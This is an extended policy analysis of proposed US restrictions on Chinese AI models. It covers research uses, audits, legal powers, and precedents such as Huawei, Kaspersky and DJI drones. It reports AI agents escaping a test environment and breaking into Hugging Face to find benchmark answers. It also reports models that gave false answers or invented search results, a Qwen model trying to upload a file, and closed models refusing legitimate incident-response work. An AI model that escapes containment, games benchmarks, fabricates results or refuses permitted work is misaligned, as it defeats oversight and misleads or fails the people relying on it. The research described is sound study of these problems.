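A ban's effect on safety research would depend on why the researchers chose a Chinese model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Qwen3 models because they are censored. The paper tests ways of getting true answers from a model that has learned the facts but gives false ones. Earlier researchers had trained models to lie for this purpose, but artificial lies may be unusually easy to detect. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, but they occasionally give correct ones, which shows that they have learned the facts.

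The team compiled 90 questions on censored subjects and more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers, then tried a range of methods on two Qwen3 models small enough to run on a single chip. Showing the model truthful answers to unrelated questions, retraining it on general examples of honesty, and dropping the usual chat format to let it continue a piece of text each worked fairly well, though no method eliminated the false answers. Asking the censored model to judge its own output detected false answers almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes were about as accurate and needed less computation.

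An American model would have been a poor substitute. Casademunt and colleagues considered a version of R1 that DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama, but dropped it because it gave significantly fewer false answers. American models do sometimes mislead users without anyone training them to. The paper mentions an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 that made up the results of a search, but outsiders can't read that model's activations.

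*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up to the insecure-code experiment, would have been easier to move to an American model. It compares the outputs and internal workings of three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to test whether training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training: the base model before its training as an assistant, the finished assistant, and a version retrained on insecure code. Several American model families offer both a base model and an assistant that anyone can retrain. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in Llama and Google's Gemma, so the study could probably have used an American model.

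Qwen is not always the better choice for such work. Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* notes that Alibaba did not release the base model for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so nobody outside Alibaba could repeat the three-way comparison on it.

Some tasks hardly depend on which model is used. Dunivin used DeepSeek V4 Flash to label passages of text for the count of papers, and an American model could almost certainly have done that.

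Researchers can also use less powerful models than many businesses need. Half of the open-weight models that Dong and colleagues could measure had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Meta's models, mainly the Llama family, appeared in 15,126 papers, well ahead of Qwen. An American model is clearly better for some questions. Unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so a researcher can search for the text from which a model may have learned a behaviour.

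Still, American researchers would have fewer model families to test. A result shown in Qwen, Llama and Gemma is more likely to hold for language models in general than one shown only in Llama and Gemma. Researchers would also lose access to the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese. Casademunt and colleagues checked their best methods on DeepSeek-R1 and on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

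### Outside tests of Chinese models

Much of the public evidence about the security of Chinese models comes from private testers who ran the weights themselves. CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive words made R1's code less secure, and Cohere caught a Qwen model trying to upload a file. If a ban on business use had applied to testing, American companies that run such tests would have faced legal risk, and supporters of restrictions would have lost some of their best evidence.

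A ban would probably hurt smaller testers most. Their work includes *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* and Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026). Agarwal tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, and through another company that hosted the official weights without a filter. The model's step-by-step reasoning was on only in the first test, so comparing the results would not isolate the filter's effect. The second test is closer to what someone who downloads K3 would get. If American hosts had to drop K3, an auditor would need a foreign host or enough hardware to run a 1.56-terabyte model.

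Government testing would probably continue under a ban. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3's hacking ability before Moonshot released the weights, and Congress is unlikely to stop its own testers. But that assessment covered only hacking, while Agarwal also looked at honesty, persuasion and K3's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that restrictions would make Chinese models "opaque to us while leaving them available to everyone else". That is an overstatement, because Americans could still read the results of British or Japanese tests of the models, though they would have much more trouble checking them.

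### How Hugging Face came to use GLM-5.2

The break-in that Hugging Face analysed with GLM-5.2 lasted from July 9 to July 13, 2026. OpenAI later disclosed that the attacking agents were its own. They ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, and had escaped from a closed test environment. Forlini (2026) explains in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a hacking benchmark.

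The attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff wanted AI to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This required submitting real attack commands, and the closed models that the staff tried first "refused a large part of that work". Forlini identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attackers' data and the credentials in it stayed inside the company.

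*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) treats the episode as a sign of how much the two countries' AI industries rely on each other. The episode is a better argument for open-weight models in general than for Chinese ones. GLM-5.2 was useful because it was capable, did not refuse the work and could run in-house. A good American open-weight model might have met all three needs, but Hugging Face did not report trying one, so nobody knows whether Nvidia's Nemotron or OpenAI's gpt-oss would have been good enough.

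Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model before an attack, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Anthropic could deal with the refusals by verifying security teams and relaxing its filters for them, though those teams would then have to send the stolen credentials to Anthropic's servers. Under a ban, a company that had prepared an American model would have been fine, but one that had not would have lost time during the break-in, when it could hardly wait for a government waiver.

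### What an exemption would have to cover

Senator Hawley's import ban, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), has no exemption for research, even for a scientist looking for backdoors in Qwen. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, point out that the import clause could also cover common programming tools such as PyTorch and vLLM, because engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed code to them. Researchers use both tools to study American models.

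Two narrower bills show that an exemption is easy to write. The No Adversarial AI Act, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, would let an agency head approve exceptions for "scientifically valid research" or for "evaluation, training, testing, or analysis", with written notice to the White House budget office and Congress. A bill described by the Office of Senator Cassidy (2025) would stop federal contractors from using DeepSeek on government contracts but let the Commerce Secretary grant case-by-case waivers for research or national security.

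Requiring a doctoral student with a three-month project to get a waiver from a cabinet secretary would be a heavy burden. If Congress banned private use, an automatic exemption for research and security testing would work better. A company might then describe an ordinary product trial as research, but Congress could limit the exemption to work that doesn't serve customers. Even Just Security's milder proposal, which would admit models to the market only after safety tests, needs some exemption, because testers have to run models that have not yet passed.

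The exemption would also have to cover the sites where researchers download models. If Hugging Face, an American company, had to remove Chinese models, exempt researchers would need to get them from a Chinese site or a European copy, and an import clause might forbid both. They would also lose derivative models that other researchers had published, such as a Qwen coding model deliberately made hostile. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe, and laboratories would need to know too. One solution is to let repositories keep the files and release them only to approved users, as Hugging Face already does with some models.

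### Joint work with Chinese researchers

Most of the proposed restrictions would not restrict joint research, but Hawley's bill would make it a crime for Americans to do AI research "in collaboration with" a Chinese university, laboratory or company. A university that broke the rule could be fined up to $100 million and would lose its federal grants, and an individual could be fined up to $1 million. The bill would also add the offence to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a foreign researcher with a green card could be deported over a joint paper.

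A ban could affect a great deal of joint research. American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which uses data from Georgetown University. Gupta and Reddie write that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, and that US-Chinese collaborations account for over 10% of AI papers in top venues. The Deep View reports that WIRED found only about 3% at NeurIPS, perhaps because WIRED counted institutions and not individual authors. None of these figures is specific to safety research. Gupta and Reddie also ask whether Chinese doctoral students in the United States could finish projects they had begun with their former universities.

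Another clause of the Senate bill would forbid Americans to transfer "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from a Chinese organisation. On a plain reading, an American researcher who discovered a new way to hijack agents that run on Qwen would commit an offence by emailing the details to Alibaba so that it could fix the next version.

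## What do the bans on Huawei equipment and other foreign technology show?

The House chairmen begin their November 2026 report by comparing Chinese AI models to Huawei and ZTE's telecom equipment and DJI's drones. The foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, describes a cheap foreign product that spreads before the US government understands the danger. Removing it then "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars". That is a fair account of Huawei's case, and AI models have spread in much the same way. But a firm can replace an AI model far faster and more cheaply than a carrier can rebuild a phone network.

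### How Huawei equipment got into rural networks

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese companies that make radios and switches for phone and internet networks. After an investigation of about a year, the House intelligence committee concluded on October 8, 2012, that it could trust neither company to be free of Chinese state influence. It recommended that government agencies keep the companies' equipment out of their systems and urged private carriers to choose other suppliers, though the carriers had no legal duty to comply.

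The public evidence was thin. The committee relied heavily on the companies' failure to answer its questions about their ownership and their ties to the Communist Party. It mentioned odd incidents at American companies that used the equipment but described none of them in detail, and it put further evidence in a classified annex. According to Converge Digest, ZTE replied that the committee had focused "too narrowly on vendor locations not on equipment security" and had ignored Western suppliers whose equipment also came from Chinese factories. In *China Cyber Threat*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Scissors and Bucci (2012) asked Congress to take important parts of the report seriously but not to use it as "an excuse for protectionism".

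Before the bans, the largest American carriers mostly avoided Huawei, partly because of government pressure. Small rural carriers kept buying from it because the equipment was cheap and worked. A carrier with a few thousand customers spread over a large area has few customers paying for each tower. Until November 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, also let rural carriers spend federal subsidies on Huawei and ZTE equipment.

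Congress first restricted procurement, through Section 889 of a defence act passed in August 2018. Since August 2019, the section has barred federal agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on Huawei, ZTE or three other Chinese manufacturers. Since August 2020, it has also barred agencies from signing contracts with any company that itself uses such equipment as an essential part of a system. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), the implementing rule in the Federal Register, states that this second ban applies "regardless of whether that usage is in performance of work under a Federal contract". A company that repairs Navy trucks could therefore lose the contract because its office network runs on a Huawei switch.

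The agencies estimated that the second half would cost contractors at least $12 billion in the first year. Nearly all of that came from a form in which a company declares whether it uses the equipment:

3 hours × $94.76 an hour × 102,792 companies × 378 forms each ≈ $11 billion.

The agencies expected to reduce the cost by letting companies make one declaration a year. They assumed that about 74% of the registered vendors that would have to study the rule were small businesses. They could not estimate the cost of replacing the equipment, because they had almost no data on where it was. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), which lobbies for business, complained that replacement could be expensive and take several months.

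The House chairmen's proposed bar on Chinese models in federal contract work seems narrower than the second half of Section 889, because it apparently would not cover a contractor's private work. But contractors would probably still have to make a similar declaration, and identifying the base model inside a supplier's software is harder than finding a network switch in an office.

### Rip and replace

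Section 889 did not require rural carriers without federal contracts to remove any equipment. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which President Trump signed in March 2020, went further. It required the FCC to publish a list, known as the Covered List, of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It also created a programme, nicknamed "rip and replace", to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, destroying and replacing the listed equipment. The FCC then required carriers that take its subsidies to remove that equipment. The first Covered List, published in March 2021, included Huawei and ZTE.

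Congress set aside $1.9 billion for the programme. The Verge reports that the FCC approved applications from 85 carriers. Their approved costs came to $4.98 billion, which left the programme $3.08 billion short. At first the FCC could promise small carriers only about 40% of their approved costs, and many could not afford to finish the work with that amount. In December 2024, more than two years after the FCC had approved the applications, Congress let it borrow the missing $3.08 billion.

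As of June 15, 2026, carriers had removed all the listed equipment in 53 of 126 projects, or 42%, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The share of equipment removed may well be higher, because this figure counts only finished projects. By late May, the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, still less than the first appropriation. Most carriers had a deadline of May 8, and the FCC granted extensions to most of those that missed it.

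About 35% of the carriers still reporting said they had trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% reported a shortage of workers, 15% blamed the weather and 11% reported trouble with permits or site access. But money had probably been the largest obstacle. The FCC's December 2025 report showed only 13 completed projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). That number quadrupled in the next six months, once carriers had full funding and a deadline.

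The FCC repaid the Treasury loan in September 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) reports that the money came from a June auction of radio frequencies, which drew winning bids of $3.572 billion. The public still paid for the removal, because the government could have spent the auction money on something else.

The public evidence against Huawei became somewhat stronger during these years. In 2022, CNN reported that an FBI investigation had found that Huawei equipment near American military bases could capture or disrupt military communications, but no public case showed that China had used it that way. Huawei and ZTE have denied that their equipment is a security risk.

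No American company emerged to replace the banned Chinese companies. The main suppliers of complete mobile networks outside China are Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea, and American carriers bought mostly from them. The ban worked without a domestic industry because it excluded particular Chinese companies and still allowed carriers to buy from companies in allied countries.

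### Britain gave its carriers seven years

Britain knew Huawei's equipment much better because, from 2010, a centre in Banbury that Huawei paid for and British intelligence supervised examined the company's software. In 2019, the centre's oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering, and British officials said they did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Years of access to the code had revealed carelessness but could not rule out deliberate flaws, and tests of Chinese AI models have had similar results.

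In January 2020, the British government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the network and cap its share of the rest at 35%. The United States then restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around parts they could not vouch for. In July 2020, the British government told carriers to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

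The government estimated that its decisions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion in total and delay 5G by two to three years. The carriers had to pay, and BT, one of the largest, put its own cost at about £500 million. The carriers had warned Parliament that removing Huawei's equipment by 2023 would cause blackouts, and asked for at least five years, preferably seven.

The United States needed about $5 billion to replace banned equipment at a group of mostly small carriers, while Britain expected to replace it in its main national networks for perhaps half as much. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the British one is an advance estimate and covers only 5G. Britain's seven-year phase-in probably explains much of the difference, because it let carriers wait until many of their radios were due for replacement anyway and then buy from Nokia instead of Huawei. British carriers also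 had a strong reason to keep costs down, because nobody was going to reimburse them.

### Kaspersky and the end of updates

Software is a closer comparison for AI, and the best-known case is Kaspersky, a Russian company that makes antivirus programs. An antivirus program can read nearly every file on a computer, and it constantly contacts its maker's servers for descriptions of new viruses. A hostile government that controlled the maker could use that connection to copy files or install malware.

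The US government removed Kaspersky's products from its own systems after a directive in September 2017. On June 20, 2024, the Commerce Department banned them from the American market, under rules on technology linked to foreign adversaries. It did so in stages:

- From July 20, Kaspersky could not sign up new American customers.
- From September 29, it could not send updates to existing ones.
- From the same date, nobody could resell its software in the United States or build it into other products.

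Using the software remained legal under the order. The Commerce Department said that people who kept it would face no penalty but would bear the risk themselves. The department didn't need to search anyone's computer, because an antivirus program that can't detect the latest viruses soon becomes nearly useless.

There was more public evidence against Kaspersky than against Huawei. In October 2017, American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor, and that Israeli spies had seen them do it. Kaspersky admitted that its program had copied secret files from such a computer, but said it had deleted them and hadn't given them to anyone. Even so, the Commerce Department based its order mainly on what the Russian government could force Kaspersky to do, and Kaspersky called these concerns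 theoretical.

Customers received no public money to replace their Kaspersky software. Kaspersky closed its American business and transferred roughly a million customers to an American product called UltraAV, and some were surprised when it installed itself on their computers. But the software was easy to replace, because Windows already included a free antivirus program and several American companies had sold others for decades.

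If the Commerce Department issued the same order against Alibaba, the online shop from earlier sections could no longer use Alibaba's API. American hosts would probably have to stop renting out Qwen, and software companies would have to stop selling products built on it, because the Kaspersky order covered resale and integration as well as direct sales. But the shop could legally keep using its own copy of Qwen to answer questions about late parcels. Kaspersky's software gradually became less useful after the ban, so the ban needed almost no enforcement, but a downloaded model would lose hardly any of its usefulness.

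### Drones, routers and the ban on whole categories

The chairmen's other example is DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the drones Americans fly. In December 2024, Congress gave the security agencies a year to examine DJI and a smaller Chinese rival, Autel. If they made no finding by then, both companies would go on the Covered List automatically.

The administration went much further just before the deadline. On December 21, 2025, a group of federal agencies declared that all foreign-produced drones and their critical components pose an unacceptable risk, and the next day the FCC added them to the list. A new French or Japanese drone now needs an exemption, as a Chinese one does. In their determination, attached to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), the agencies gave an economic reason as well as a security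 one, writing that drones and their critical components "must be produced in the United States".

The FCC's power comes from its control over devices that emit radio signals. Most electronic devices need its approval before anyone can import or sell them, and a listed product cannot get it. Models that already had approval can stay on sale, but modified versions need new approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). The FCC (2025) told owners they could keep flying the drones they had. The restriction therefore at first blocked only new models and did not require anyone to remove existing ones.

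The FCC has since proposed tightening the restrictions. Its plan of July 17, 2026 would bar nine companies from importing or marketing even drones and cameras that it had already approved. Owners could still legally fly the drones they already have, as the lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht stresses in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026).

The published evidence is mostly about what drones could do. The determination mentions attacks in Ukraine, smuggling by drug cartels, and the World Cup and Olympics as possible targets. It adds that foreign makers could collect data or disable drones through software updates. It gives no example of DJI sending an American customer's data to the Chinese government. Much of this evidence has little to do with where a drone was made, since cartels and terrorists can also fly American drones.

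DJI is challenging its place on a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. On August 14, 2026, a federal appeals court sent part of the case back to the lower court, saying that there was "no publicly stated rationale" for the claim that DJI contributes to China's defence industry (Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). The appeals court found that the lower court should not have relied on the unclassified record alone, but it did not clear DJI.

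The government has no programme to pay farmers or police departments for new drones. They can keep flying their old ones, but if they later have to buy a more expensive brand, they will pay the extra cost themselves. American substitutes are still scarce. 3D Robotics, once the leading American maker of consumer drones, stopped making them in 2016 because it could not match DJI's prices, and Skydio left the consumer market in 2023.

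The government's exemptions suggest that it knows this. In January 2026, the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list for a year (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Covered List Updated to Include Certain Drones and Related Components*, 2026). In July, it extended its exceptions to 2028 (Edwards, *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban*, 2026). On November 20, the day of the House report, the FCC let 71 companies keep importing listed drones, routers, robots and power inverters. In return, the companies promised to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs as they move production, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Most of the American production that the ban was meant to encourage has been promised but not yet delivered.

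The FCC added foreign-made home routers to its Covered List in March 2026, but it treated their updates differently from Kaspersky's. It allowed existing foreign-made routers to receive software updates, including security fixes, until at least March 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Covered List to Include Foreign-Manufactured Consumer Routers*. The difference makes sense because many of these routers come from American brands with factories in Asia, and a router without security fixes is easy to attack. Regulators who banned foreign AI models would also have to decide whether to allow updates. A new version of Qwen could contain a backdoor that the old version lacked, but it might also resist hijacking better.

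### Does AI repeat the pattern?

The table compares the three American cases with two ways of using a Chinese model.

| | Huawei and ZTE equipment | Kaspersky antivirus | DJI drones | Chinese model through the developer's API | Chinese model on American machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Radios and switches on towers and in buildings | None; a program on each computer | A drone and its controller | None in the United States | None; a file on a server |
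| Remote access by the maker | Possible through maintenance and updates | Constant, with access to most files | Possible through the app and updates | Complete; the developer runs the model | None, unless someone connects the model to outside tools |
| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy a radio | Easy, but a copy without updates soon loses its value | Nobody can copy a drone | The customer never holds the weights | Very easy; anyone can copy, rename and retrain it |
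| Cost of removal | About $5 billion for 85 carriers, over several years | The price of another program, or nothing | The price of a new drone; no removal order so far | Some engineering work | Some engineering work, plus the search for copies |
| Available substitutes | Swedish, Finnish and South Korean | Many American ones | Few American ones at similar prices | Good American closed models | American closed models; weaker American open-weight ones |

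The chairmen are right about how these technologies spread. Rural carriers bought Huawei radios for much the same reasons Airbnb chose Qwen, and official warnings persuaded few buyers in either case. The government was also careless both times. It subsidised Huawei purchases for years after the 2012 warning and later ran an Alibaba model on its own regulations website.

The chairmen are much less convincing about removal. Smalley summarises their warning as one of several years' work and billions in taxpayers' money. Yet in the same foreword, they write that replacing a model and its derivatives "can take months of work", which is closer to what DoorDash told them. The carriers' delays came from scarce radios, bad weather, and missing permits and crews, none of which affects an engineer connecting a chatbot to a new model. For a small firm, the work costs closer to $18,000 than to the average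 carrier's $60 million.

This difference weakens the chairmen's main lesson from Huawei, which is that Washington should act early. Delay was expensive with telecom equipment because every new tower added to the later cost of replacement. Firms replace their AI models every few months or years anyway, so the cost of removing them does not build up in the same way. The government would lose much less by waiting a year for better evidence, or for a better American model, than it did by letting rural carriers keep buying from Huawei. The exception is a Chinese model deeply integrated into a larger system, because each year of further development could make it harder to replace.

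Finding the product is the one task that is clearly harder with AI, as the chairmen say, because a derivative model may have a new name. This is a good argument for better provenance records but a weaker one for a ban, which would be only as effective as those records.

The drone case best supports the chairmen's argument. DJI's low prices helped drive American manufacturers out of the consumer market, and when the government finally acted, it had to exempt many foreign products. Cheap Chinese models could do similar damage to American developers of open-weight models. But drone buyers had few good American alternatives, while a firm that loses Qwen can switch to a closed American model the same week if it can afford it and doesn't need to hold the weights.

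The Huawei rule named particular Chinese companies, so under a similar rule for AI, a firm that needs model weights could still use a model from Mistral, a French company. A rule modelled on the drone restriction would exclude Mistral too, unless it obtained an exemption.

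## Does US law allow a ban?

Congress could probably ban the commercial use of Chinese models, and the Commerce Department probably wouldn't need a new law to stop American companies from hosting them. A ban on publishing or downloading the weights would be much harder to defend in court. No court seems to have decided whether weights are speech, and the answer may depend on what people do with them.

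| Power | What it could block | Does it reach a copy that a firm already has? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's supply-chain rules (ICTS) | Hosting, sale, updates, API access and use | Yes on paper, because the rules cover "use" |
| Sanctions under emergency powers | Payments to a named developer and other dealings with it | Doubtful, if the developer has kept no interest in the copy |
| Entity List | Sending American goods, software or technology to the developer | No |
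| Procurement law | Use by agencies and some contractors | Yes, but only for them |
| Trade commission orders | Imported physical goods | No |
| A new statute | Whatever Congress chooses, within the Constitution | Yes, if Congress includes use |

### Commerce's supply-chain rules

Executive Order 13873, issued in May 2019, lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit deals in information and communications technology and services (ICTS) when a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction designed, developed, made or supplied them. The Secretary must also find an undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage or a threat to national security, according to the Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024). China is a listed adversary, and any company headquartered there is covered, so Commerce would not have to prove that Beijing controls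 Alibaba.

The rules fit AI models well. The eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions* includes electronic transmission in "importation" and counts the "use" of a product, as well as its purchase, as a transaction. The section on scope, reproduced by CustomsMobile, names artificial intelligence and covers transactions since January 19, 2021, before any of the Chinese models in this debate existed. In principle, Commerce could order the online shop to stop running the copy of Qwen it has already downloaded.

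The shop would have one good defence, because the rules apply only if a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest in the property. Moonshot clearly has an interest when a large American host sells Kimi K3, because the licence requires the host to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Alibaba's interest in Qwen3 is less clear. It gave the model away under an irrevocable licence, and it may not own a copyright in the weights, since American copyright protects what people create and a training program computed the weights. The government would reply that the rules cover an interest "of any nature whatsoever". Courts have read similar words broadly in sanctions cases, so Commerce might well win.

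*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, in Just Security, suggests two precedents for using these rules on AI. They are the 2024 Kaspersky order, which targets one company, and a January 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars, which covers a whole category of products. Neither fits published weights very well. The Kaspersky order let customers keep using the software, and the car rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it without sharing the changes. A similar exemption for AI might allow Qwen but still restrict a version that a vendor has modified and kept private.

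Commerce must normally issue an initial decision and let the parties respond before it prohibits anything. A host could use that time to propose safeguards, such as testing the model. The rules on CustomsMobile also let Commerce consider existing procurement bans when it assesses the risk, so the DHS order against DeepSeek could help justify a wider ban. Commerce would still need good evidence, because a court can overturn a decision that an agency has not adequately explained. An appeals court criticised the Pentagon's listing of DJI for much the same reason.

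### The exemption for information

The supply-chain rules get their authority from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), so they share its limits. IEEPA lets the President block imports, payments and other dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The emergency declared in 2019 already covers foreign adversaries' technology. Treasury could also use IEEPA to impose the sanctions Bessent threatened.

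But the President may not use IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988. It covers films, photographs and news wire feeds, among other things. In 1994, Congress added CD-ROMs and the phrase "regardless of format or medium of transmission", as the court recounts in *Tiktok Inc. v. Trump*.

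The first attempt to ban TikTok, in 2020, led to lawsuits by TikTok and, in *Marland v. Trump*, by some of the people who made videos for it. Federal judges blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions in both cases. The American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2021) reports a finding that the ban was "at minimum, an indirect regulation" of trade in informational materials. The government had targeted an app, but Americans used it to exchange videos.

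A file of weights might qualify for the exemption too, because its developer has published it and people use it mainly to get text. The government would answer that a model is a tool, more like a spreadsheet program than a film. The Kaspersky order and the car rule don't help much with this question, because hardly anyone uses antivirus programs or car software to get information.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes Anthropic's Fable and its outputs as "arguably informational materials", and notes that a lawsuit filed in June 2026 makes this argument against the order that took Fable offline. The essay also says Treasury's version of the exemption for informational materials covers only those that already exist. If courts accept that limit, the exemption could protect published weights better than an API, which produces each answer on request. It would then be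 harder for the government to ban local copies of a Chinese model, which send no data to China, than an API that sends users' data there.

### Zhipu is on the Entity List, and Americans still use its models

Zhipu's models have remained available in the US since the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025. Just Security reports that they have appeared in the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf. Eighteen months after the listing, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in it had suffered. These uses contradict what a source close to the administration told Axios, that an Entity List entry would cut off American access.

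Nobody may send chips, software or technology covered by American export rules to Zhipu without a licence, even from a third country. The listing does not prohibit Americans from downloading GLM, running it, selling access to it or paying Zhipu for it.

An American firm could still break the export rules by accident. If one of the shop's engineers sends unpublished source code to Zhipu's own API to have it checked, Commerce could argue that the engineer has exported technology to a listed company. A host that privately sends Zhipu a technical fix for GLM runs the same risk. Publishing the fix for everyone would probably avoid that risk, because the rules exempt published software and information. So Axios's source was partly right about Zhipu's API, at least for firms that send it proprietary code.

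A listing could also reduce American access indirectly, by making it harder for the developer to buy chips and so slowing work on its next model. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A month later, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it "seems certain" the administration will list some Chinese companies. By mid-October, the administration had still not listed any Chinese company over distillation.

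### Federal buyers and the trade commission

The government has much more freedom to choose its own software. The 2018 procurement law behind the DeepSeek order covers even models that an agency has already downloaded, but it does not apply to firms that do no business with the federal government.

Congress is considering broader procurement rules. According to Zhou, section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would keep models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, out of the Pentagon. It would also exclude models substantially derived from theirs, even through distillation, so an American model trained heavily on answers from Alibaba's Qwen could be excluded even if it contained none of Qwen's weights. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on October 1, would ban Chinese models across the federal government and stop agencies from buying software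 built on them. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

The International Trade Commission handles complaints about unfair imports, including goods made with stolen trade secrets. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), an appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers material things, not electronic data. ClearCorrect made dental aligners in Texas from digital models of patients' teeth, which an affiliate in Pakistan sent over the internet. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, a Just Security article that prefers bringing complaints to the commission, overlooks this decision when it calls the commission "fully empowered" to exclude infringing items.

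Under that decision, the commission could not stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3. It might be able to exclude a robot that arrives with the model installed, but Anthropic would first have to prove trade secret theft.

### What a new statute could do

Congress can avoid the Berman Amendment by passing a separate law, as it did with TikTok after the 2020 ban failed. In April 2024, it gave TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, a choice between selling the platform and losing access to American app stores and hosting companies. The law did not penalize users. *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) calls it the first federal statute that could remove a major social media platform from the American market.

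A statute would also be safer from legal challenge than an agency rule. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that agencies would need new legislation to license AI models. The paper is about dangerous models from any country, but a company fighting a hosting ban could use the same argument. Commerce's supply-chain rules mention AI, but IEEPA, the statute they rest on, does not.

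Congress would have to define AI carefully, because a court can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Gupta and Reddie point out that the definition in Senator Hawley's bill covers almost any software that uses computation "to determine outcomes". An engineer facing up to 20 years in prison would certainly argue that this definition is too vague.

The TikTok law also shows that a president might not enforce a ban that Congress has passed. Wang and Lee write that executive suspensions complicated the law's implementation until a deal put TikTok's American operations under a majority-American joint venture. Alibaba could try a similar deal for its API, but it has no control over the shop's copy of Qwen3 to sell.

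### Are weights speech or a tool?

Any statute must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. An American user, host or researcher could rely on it, but Alibaba, which is based in Hangzhou, could not, because foreign organisations abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

The main precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the State Department required Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers express ideas in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The court did not extend this to object code, the version that a machine runs. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued another, so *Bernstein* is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also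 protected source code but said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights resemble object code. Even an expert cannot understand a model's billions of numbers by reading them, and people mostly use weights to make a computer do something. Mark and Scher agree, though they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model.

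However, weights could still be speech even though people can't read them unaided, just as they can't read microfilm with the naked eye. Safety researchers learn from weights by analysing them with other programs, much as scientists learn from measurements. Rozenshtein considers this comparison with scientific data but replies that weights are still mainly used to run a model. That is true for the shop, but much less so for a researcher looking for a backdoor.

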